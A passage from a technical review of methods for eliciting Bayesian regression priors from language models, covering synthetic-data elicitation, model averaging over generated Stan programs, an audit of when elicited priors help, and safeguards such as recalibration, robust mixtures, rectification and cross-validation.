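The cancer data are a cleaner test because the records of these 508 patients were not public, so no model could have memorized them. LoID did best on this dataset. However, a regression trained on representative data reached an AUC of 0.998, which is suspiciously high for predicting whether a cancer will return, so one of the features may have revealed the outcome.

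### Fitting the prior to invented data

Gouk and Gao (2024), in *Automated Prior Elicitation from Large Language Models for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, had a language model generate artificial data, an approach that Selby and colleagues call indirect elicitation. For the cake, the model would write imaginary recipes, each with its ingredients and with a label for whether it takes more than 45 minutes. These cases enter the analysis through a likelihood term of their own. If $p_0$ is a vague starting prior and $(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{y}_i)$ are the invented cases, the general form is

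$$p(\beta) \propto p_0(\beta)\prod_i p(\tilde{y}_i \mid \tilde{x}_i, \beta)$$

The model generates whole cases rather than single numbers. It does not have to work with log-odds coefficients, which removes errors of conversion and units. The method assumes that the invented cases have realistic relationships between features and outcomes, and that they vary as much as real ones do.

The researcher has to decide how much weight to give the invented cases, because adding more of them narrows the prior. Suppose 50 cases imply a coefficient of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.4, which the researcher uses as the prior's scale. If real data give an estimate of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2, the posterior mean is 0.18. If the language model generates 200 cases in the same way, the prior's scale falls to 0.2 and the posterior mean rises to 0.30. With 3,200 cases, the scale is 0.05 and the posterior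 mean is 0.48. The extra cases add no real information, so the researcher should limit the total weight of the invented cases, for example to that of ten real ones.

### Letting the model write the statistical model

All of these methods assume that the researcher has already chosen the right kind of regression. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, leaves this choice to the language model as well. The user describes the problem in plain words, and the language model writes many complete programs in Stan, a language for Bayesian statistics. Each program specifies the unknown quantities, their priors and how the data depend on them. If $t$ is the description, $x$ the data, $z$ the quantity to predict and $m$ a program, the final answer is

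$$p(z \mid x, t) = \sum_m p(m \mid x, t)\,p(z \mid x, m), \qquad p(m \mid x, t) \propto p(m \mid t)\,p(x \mid m)$$

The first factor of the weight, $p(m \mid t)$, is how often the language model writes the program. The second, $p(x \mid m)$, is the marginal likelihood, the probability the program gives to the data before being conditioned on them. In practice, Domke samples many programs and weights each by its marginal likelihood alone, because programs that the model writes often already appear more often in the sample.

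Suppose a coin gave 14 heads in 20 flips, as in one of Domke's tests, and the language model wrote two programs. The first fixes the probability of heads at 50%. The second treats all probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives a posterior mean of 68%. The marginal likelihood of the observed sequence is 0.00000095 for the first program and 0.00000123 for the second, so their weights are 44% and 56%, and the combined estimate is 60%. If nine out of ten programs had fixed the probability at 50%, their total weight would be 87% and the estimate 52%.

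The readout is therefore a sampled distribution over whole programs. The final posteriors changed in sensible directions when the user described the coin as new from the US mint, unexamined, or visibly bent. The method assumes that the language model writes varied programs and at least one of them is good. In Domke's analysis, the number of programs needed grows sharply if the model rarely writes the ones that fit the data best.

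Domke used Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote 1,024 programs per problem in 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor. He made up new problems and data to rule out memorized solutions. He mainly compared his method with a flat average, which gives every working program the same weight.

In one problem, a user had recorded rain on eight of 22 days, including the last three, and wanted a forecast for the next day. Many of the 960 programs that ran successfully treated the days as independent and predicted a chance of rain near the base rate of 36%. The unweighted average was 57%. The weighted average was 79% and came almost entirely from one program that modeled dependence over several days. Domke says the weather matched the previous day's in 14 of 21 cases, but the series he prints has 17 matches, or 81%. Counting those matches, a much simpler method, would have given nearly the same forecast as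 the weighted average.

The weights did not obviously improve the results on two other problems, about election polls and city temperatures. They clearly helped in estimating how the density of gold varied along a rod, at least with 150 measurements. That problem was also the hardest to program, partly because the description deliberately left out the data types. Only 71 of 16,384 programs ran, and one of them received almost all the weight. An average over thousands of programs can therefore depend almost entirely on one program and the prior the language model wrote into it.

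The weights can also be wrong for technical reasons. If a program declares that a quantity is positive and gives it a normal prior centered on 0, Stan drops the negative half without rescaling the rest, so the prior's total probability is only 0.5. The program gets half the weight it should, and with three such quantities it gets an eighth. Researchers should correct these priors by hand in the programs with the largest weights and check that the answer stays about the same.

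## Deciding how far to trust an elicited prior

An elicited prior can improve or spoil a regression on a dozen recipes, and published tests of such priors have found both. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, an audit by Ran Zou and Yang Liu, looks for the conditions under which each happens. It examines the most direct method, in which the model states a center and a scale for every coefficient. When such a prior appears to help, the model may have memorized the benchmark data, or the prior may have looked good only because it was compared with a weak competitor. The audit tries to rule out both explanations.

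### How the audit works

Zou and Liu elicited priors from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model. They gave each model a description of the dataset and a list of its features, and asked for a mean and a standard deviation for each standardized coefficient. They then combined the resulting prior with 20 to 100 random rows of data and predicted other rows, repeating this with 100 random splits.

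They tested for memorization in several ways. In one test, they replaced the feature names with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, and removed the description of the dataset. In another, they used 1,434 New York City house sales from 20 May to 30 June 2026, after the training data of both models ended. They also attached the descriptions to the wrong columns to see whether the model would follow the descriptions or the columns. To measure the harm an elicited prior could do, they drew the coefficients of one artificial problem at random before asking the model about them, so the prior could be right only by chance.

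Zou and Liu compared the elicited prior with whichever of four priors centered on zero did best on the dataset. This is a demanding standard, since an analyst with 20 rows can't know in advance which of the four will do best. The simplest was the standard normal. Two others had scales estimated from the data, either one scale for all coefficients or one for each. The fourth was ridge regression, which pulls all coefficients toward zero with a strength chosen by cross-validation.

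### Where the elicited centers helped

The table shows the root-mean-square prediction error with 20 rows of training data.

| Problem | Best zero-centered prior | Elicited prior | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California housing, artificial outcomes | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California housing, real prices | 1.726 | 2.160 | +25.1% |

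For New York, the advantage shrank to 3.4% with 35 sales and 2.2% with 50, and it was gone by 100. The gain at 20 sales would have been 10%, nearly twice as large, if the elicited prior had been compared only with the standard normal prior. The outcomes are standardized, so always predicting the average price would give an error of roughly 1. With 20 sales, even the better regression was therefore of little use for predicting a single price. The coefficient estimates improved more, with an error 25% below that of the best classical prior.

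The poor result on real California prices comes from a few houses with extreme features. Among test houses within the range of the training data, the elicited prior had the lowest error of all, 0.686 compared with 0.705 for the standard normal. The elicited prior was therefore the best choice for predicting typical houses but a poor one for avoiding the largest errors.

The two language models' priors could also have opposite effects. On a breast cancer dataset, Claude's prior lowered the log-loss from 0.279 to 0.247, while Gemini's raised it to 0.323. Log-loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, so lower is better.

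To avoid picking favorable examples, Zou and Liu wrote down a selection rule before they retrieved any more datasets. The rule gave them 18 more. The elicited prior beat the best classical prior on six of these, by 1.7% to 7.4%, and came within 4% of it on eight. On the other four it was worse by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four datasets were artificial, with descriptions that didn't match how the data had been generated, so an analyst who knew where the data came from would have had reason to be wary of the elicited prior on those two.

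The audit's main limitation is that most of it relies on the small Gemini model, so the results may not carry over to stronger models. Claude gave three answers for each of five datasets, while Gemini alone supplied the priors for New York, the 18 further problems and the tests with shuffled descriptions. All the problems had between four and ten named features. The selection rule was written in advance but never lodged with an independent registry, although Zou and Liu had announced that it would be.

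### Names, signs and magnitudes

Without the names, Claude returned the standard normal prior every time, and Gemini returned means at or near zero on all 28 problems. The benefit therefore came from the names. On the New York data, the prior elicited with names had a 5.7% lower error than the one elicited without them, which is nearly the whole gain. When Zou and Liu did not allow Gemini to answer zero, it gave the coefficients a fixed pattern of alternating signs, starting with positive, and 52% of the signs were right.

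A mistake in the variable descriptions is most dangerous when the column names mean nothing by themselves. With neutral column names and shuffled descriptions, Gemini's prior followed the descriptions in all 20 rearrangements, and the error was 10% higher than with the standard normal prior. When the columns kept their real names, shuffling the descriptions made almost no difference on 17 of 28 problems. One exception was a dataset on the energy efficiency of buildings, whose columns are called X1 to X8, where a wrong description led to errors up to 53% higher than with the standard normal prior.

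The evidence so far doesn't show whether the model understands a problem or is recalling facts about, say, house prices. To test this, Zou and Liu made up three problems whose coefficients follow from known formulas, such as the one for the pressure drop in a pipe, and left the formulas out of the prompts. Gemini's priors had the right sign for every relevant feature and a mean of exactly zero for every irrelevant one. But the magnitudes were clearly off, and the prior's advantage had disappeared by 50 observations.

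Signs were less reliable on real data. Only 60% were right for diabetes, and between 50% and 88% were right on the first six of the further problems. These errors arise largely because elicited means mostly follow the effect of each feature on its own, rather than its effect with the others held fixed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that heavier batter lengthens the baking time, with a standardized coefficient of 0.5. A wider tin shortens it slightly, with a coefficient of −0.1, because the same batter lies flatter. People use wider tins for heavier batter, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. In a regression on tin width alone, the slope is

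$$-0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.3$$

A model trained on many recipes may well report that cakes in wider tins take longer to bake. This is true, but it gives the wrong sign for a prior on the effect of tin width in a regression that also includes the amount of batter, because the same amount of batter is shallower in a wider tin and bakes faster.

On the California data with artificial outcomes, Gemini's means tracked the slopes from one-feature regressions (correlation 0.98) more closely than the true coefficients (0.78). Zou and Liu tried to correct this by giving Gemini all the correlations between features and telling it to hold the other features fixed, but its answers for real California prices barely changed. Converting the answers with the correlation matrix made predictions worse on every dataset they tried. Still, elicited single-feature effects are useful when data are scarce. Prior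 centers estimated by one-feature regressions on the 20 rows gave prediction errors 7% to 13% higher than the elicited centers did.

### Why repeated answers are not independent evidence

Averaging 20 answers adds little certainty if they all share nearly the same error. To test for this, Zou and Liu subtracted the true coefficients from each elicited answer and compared the errors. The errors had an average correlation of 0.92 to 0.99, whether the answers came from the same prompt, from paraphrases or from models of different companies. The lowest correlation between any two models was 0.89.

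If $K$ answers each have an error with standard deviation $s$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}}$$

Averaging 20 independent answers reduces a typical error of $s$ to 0.22$s$. If the answers' errors have a correlation of 0.95, averaging reduces it only to 0.98$s$, so the 19 extra answers remove about 2% of the error. In the audit, the distance between the elicited and true coefficients on diabetes was 0.72 for both a single answer and the average of 20. Averaging 60 answers to 20 paraphrases, much as *AutoElicit* does, moved the prior's center slightly closer to the truth on diabetes and further away on New York and California.

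The models tend to answer in round numbers (98% of the means were multiples of 0.05), but rounding doesn't explain the correlations, because adding random noise within each step of 0.05 left them almost unchanged. The confusion between single-feature effects and coefficients explains more. After Zou and Liu removed that part of the error, the correlations between models on California fell from at least 0.96 to between 0.09 and 0.78. On the problem with random coefficients they stayed above 0.95, so the models also share errors of another kind. Agreement between two companies' models is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

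### Combining several answers

The two common ways to combine several normal priors into one differ mainly in what they assume about the errors. One of them, moment matching, replaces a mixture like *AutoElicit*'s with a single normal distribution with the same mean and variance, so disagreement between the answers makes the combined prior wider.

The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities, which adds up the precisions. If answer $k$ has mean $m_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$, the pooled mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ follow from

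$$\frac{1}{s^2} = \sum_k \frac{1}{s_k^2}, \qquad m = s^2 \sum_k \frac{m_k}{s_k^2}$$

The pool is exactly right if every answer equals the truth plus an independent error, since it is then Bayes's rule applied to $K$ separate measurements. Pooling 20 answers with the same standard deviation reduces that standard deviation by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. If all the answers share an error, pooling still shrinks the standard deviation, but the pooled mean keeps the full error.

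In the earlier example of milk's effect on baking time, suppose 20 answers have centers that average 0.5 minutes per tablespoon, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each answer has a stated scale of 0.2. The true effect is 0.1, and the recipes give an estimate of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2.

| Prior | Scale | Scales between center and truth | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
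| 20 answers, moment matching | 0.21 | 1.9 | 0.29 |
| 20 answers, logarithmic pool | 0.045 | 8.9 | 0.48 |

The logarithmic pool removes almost all the evidence from the recipes. In the audit, the coverage of its 90% intervals (how often they contained the true value) fell from 76% with one answer to 10% with 20 for the diabetes coefficients. For California, coverage fell from 42% to zero.

A very tight prior can still score well by luck. On real California house prices, the tight prior pooled from both models' answers had an error of 1.093, far lower than that of any classical prior, because it prevented wild predictions for the few extreme houses. On ordinary houses, it did worse than the moment-matched prior.

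Another option is to assume that each language model has its own constant error and to estimate how much these errors differ between models. Repeated answers from one model then can't shrink the scale below those differences. This works well only with several models, and it can't detect an error they all share. No method of combining answers can detect a shared error without data, because the answers contain no sign of it.

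### Letting the data set the scale

The stated scales are a poor guide to how much the data should count. In the audit, nominal 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the dataset and the model. Zou and Liu's first safeguard keeps the elicited centers, discards the stated scales, and chooses one common scale $\tau$ that makes the observed data most probable. In the simplest case, with $p$ uncorrelated features and the same standard error $e$ for every coefficient, the solution is

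$$\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{p}\sum_j (b_j - m_j)^2 - e^2\right)$$

Here $b_j$ is the estimate from the data alone and $m_j$ is the elicited center. The formula takes the average squared gap between the two and subtracts the amount expected by chance. Suppose the gaps for tin size, temperature, butter and milk are 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, with a standard error of 0.2. The average squared gap is 0.075, so $\tau^2$ is 0.035 and the prior gets 53% of the weight. If the average squared gap were 0.64, the prior would get only 6%.

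On the problem with random coefficients, the prior with Claude's stated scales raised the log-loss by 0.095 compared with the standard normal. Recalibrating the prior by setting its scale from the data reduced this increase to 0.023. The recalibrated prior did no worse than a wider zero-centered prior with a variance of 4. Recalibration also helped on the worst of the 18 further problems, where the prior with the stated scales had an error 57% above that of the best classical prior, and the recalibrated prior had an error 2% above it.

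Recalibration slightly increases error when the elicited prior is good. On the New York, diabetes and artificial California data, the stated scales gave errors 0.5% to 2.5% lower than the recalibrated ones. The credible intervals also become unreliable. With 20 rows, nominal 90% intervals from the recalibrated prior contained only 33% to 71% of the true coefficients. With so few coefficients and rows, $\tau$ is a rough estimate, but the posterior treats it as known. In the example above, gaps of 0.2 or less for all four features would set $\tau$ to zero and fix every coefficient at the model's guess. The recalibrated scale is therefore safer for predictions than for statements about how certain a coefficient is.

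### A mixture or a trust rule

A robust mixture combines the elicited prior with a vague one centered on zero, and weights each by how probable it makes the data. For milk, suppose the two parts start with equal weight, the elicited part has a center of 0.5 and a scale of 0.2, and the vague part is a standard normal. Given the estimate of 0.1, the elicited part's weight rises to 57%, even though its center is 0.4 above the estimate. This happens because the vague part spreads its probability so widely that little of it falls near 0.1. An estimate of −0.5 would cut the elicited part's weight to under 1%.

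The mixture thus protects against large conflicts better than against moderate ones. On the problem with random coefficients, the elicited part still had about 54% of the weight with small samples, but the harm fell to 0.010. The mixture also kept about 90% of the elicited prior's gain over the standard normal on diabetes and New York.

Zou and Liu's trust rule makes an all-or-nothing choice. It uses the elicited prior only if the centers are at least as close to the estimates from the data as zero is:

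$$\lVert m - b \rVert \le \lVert b \rVert$$

The estimates $b$ here come from a regression with the standard normal prior, which the analyst keeps if the rule rejects the elicited one. The rule rejected the elicited prior in 91% of splits on the misleading versions of the random-coefficient problem. But it becomes looser when the true coefficients are large. If the estimates are 3 and 0, elicited centers of 1 and 0 pass easily, even though the first is off by 2.

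This happened on an air quality dataset in which two features almost determine the outcome. The rule accepted the elicited prior in every split, and the error with 20 rows was 17.5% above that of the best classical prior. On space_ga, a dataset on voting, the elicited prior was nearly worthless because its centers were 6.0 away from the true coefficients, while zero was 6.1 away. The rule still accepted it in most splits. On a dataset about throat cancer, the rule rejected a helpful prior almost every time, which raised the error by 13.9%, the rule's largest loss.

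The mixture never lost more than 7.5% on the external problems, counting repeated datasets and both sample sizes. That figure seems to compare it only with the standard normal, the elicited prior and the mixture itself, not the other classical priors. On one dataset where the mixture's reported loss is zero, the published figures imply that its error was about 9% higher than the best classical prior's. The mixture is the better default of the two safeguards, but it doesn't replace a comparison with a good zero-centered prior.

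### Correcting the model with real data

A wider scale reduces the influence of a wrong prior but leaves it wrong. Choi and O'Hagan (2026), in *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors*, correct the error before they build the prior. (Sean O'Hagan is not the O'Hagan who developed SHELF.) They start from cases whose outcomes an AI system has predicted and use them as artificial data with a chosen total weight. If that weight is $\gamma$ times the weight of the real data, an estimated mean is off by

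$$\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma} \times (\text{AI mean} - \text{true mean})$$

Suppose a model's predicted baking times are 10 minutes too long on average. With $\gamma = 1$, the estimate is 5 minutes too long no matter how many recipes the researcher collects, because the weight of the artificial data grows with the number of recipes.

To rectify the predictions, Choi and O'Hagan compare predicted and true outcomes on cases where they have both. Their default method, quantile mapping, replaces each predicted value with the true value of the same rank. If the median prediction is 50 minutes and the median true time is 40, a prediction of 50 becomes 40. The order of the predictions stays the same, so the method can correct a general tendency to predict too high or too low, but not a wrong order, such as sponges ranked above fruit cakes. They repeat the correction on many random resamples of the real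 data so that the posterior includes the correction's uncertainty.

In a test on gene activity, 90% intervals based on the uncorrected predictions almost never contained the true value. After correction, their coverage was close to 90%. In a test on age and income, the corrected intervals also had about the right coverage, but they scored no better overall than methods that ignored the prior. Neither test involved a language model.

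A third test compared an uncorrected prior with a rectified one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 estimated the probabilities of six skin diseases for 235 patients, and the researchers had the true diagnoses of 58 others. The uncorrected prior raised accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, and only for a narrow range of weights. The rectified prior raised it by up to 4.9 points and helped at every weight from 0.01 to 64. The correction here was a small classifier that also used the patients' symptoms, so part of the gain may come from the classifier rather than from GPT-5.5's knowledge.

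### Choosing the strength by cross-validation

Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, take the centers and the relative confidence from the language model and set the overall strength by cross-validation. Hellton and Hammer had worked on Riegler and colleagues' study, where the directions of effects were more reliable than the widths. The method minimizes

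$$\text{misfit to the data} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j \frac{(\beta_j - m_j)^2}{v_j}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the prior has no effect, and a very large $\lambda$ fixes the coefficients at the elicited centers. The researchers try 51 values and keep the one that gives the best predictions on held-out parts of the training data. The $v_j$ are either all equal or come from the variance of 50 repeated answers. Another version also uses the correlations between coefficients in those answers.

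The priors were tested by training on one population and predicting another, such as training on American heart patients and predicting Hungarian and Swiss ones. The priors helped on four of five datasets. The largest reduction in squared error was 7.9%, on Boston house prices, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2% to 14.5%. A single application of the method could have been anywhere from 0.6% worse to 18.9% better. On the largest dataset, with about 27,000 training rows, cross-validation reduced the prior's strength to almost nothing.

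The variance of repeated answers is a doubtful measure of confidence. For four of the 11 Boston features, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same value in all 50 answers. A variance of zero would make the penalty infinite, so the researchers added a tiny constant. The method then in effect fixed those four coefficients at the model's values, which worked well on Boston. On cancer mortality, equal variances cut the error by 2.4%, while variances taken from the answers cut it by about 1%.

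The prompts also told the models the expected signs of the most important coefficients, so the signs in the priors came partly from the researchers. Langseth and colleagues report that priors with shuffled features or random signs did not explain the benefit, so the benefit depends on matching the right value to the right feature. Because of the hints, this result doesn't show how much of the matching came from the models.

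Cross-validation needs enough data to distinguish between prior strengths. On a sixth dataset, with 124 training rows, every strength did about equally well, and the rule chose a strength near zero. Cross-validation also uses only data from the training population, so it can't show whether a prior is right about a different population. The differences between candidate priors were smaller than the noise in their scores, and Langseth and colleagues conclude that the selection avoids the worst prior rather than finding the best.

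### The checks in order

For a regression of baking time on a few features, a researcher could proceed like this:

1. Fit the regression with several zero-centered priors, including one whose scale comes from the data. With a hundred or more recipes and fewer than ten features, the elicited prior will probably add nothing, and the work can stop here.
2. Check that every name and description belongs to its column, and list the pairs of strongly correlated features. For those, expect the model to describe single-feature effects, and don't rely on its signs.
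3. Elicit the prior about three times with the real names and three times with neutral ones. If the two versions are nearly the same, the model has contributed no knowledge of the subject.
4. Combine the answers by moment matching. Use the repetitions to find stray units and misread replies, and leave the scale as wide as a single answer's.
5. Replace the stated scales with one set by the data, or use the robust mixture. A data-set scale far above the stated ones means that the centers conflict with the recipes.
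6. If there are many more recipes without recorded times, have the model predict those times, and rectify the predictions on the recipes with known times before using them.
7. Compare the result with the best zero-centered prior on held-out recipes, by both mean and median error. With 20 recipes this comparison is very noisy, so a small win is no reason to drop the mixture.
8. Report the posterior with and without the elicited prior. If milk lengthens the baking time in one and shortens it in the other, readers need to know that the sign depends on the language model.
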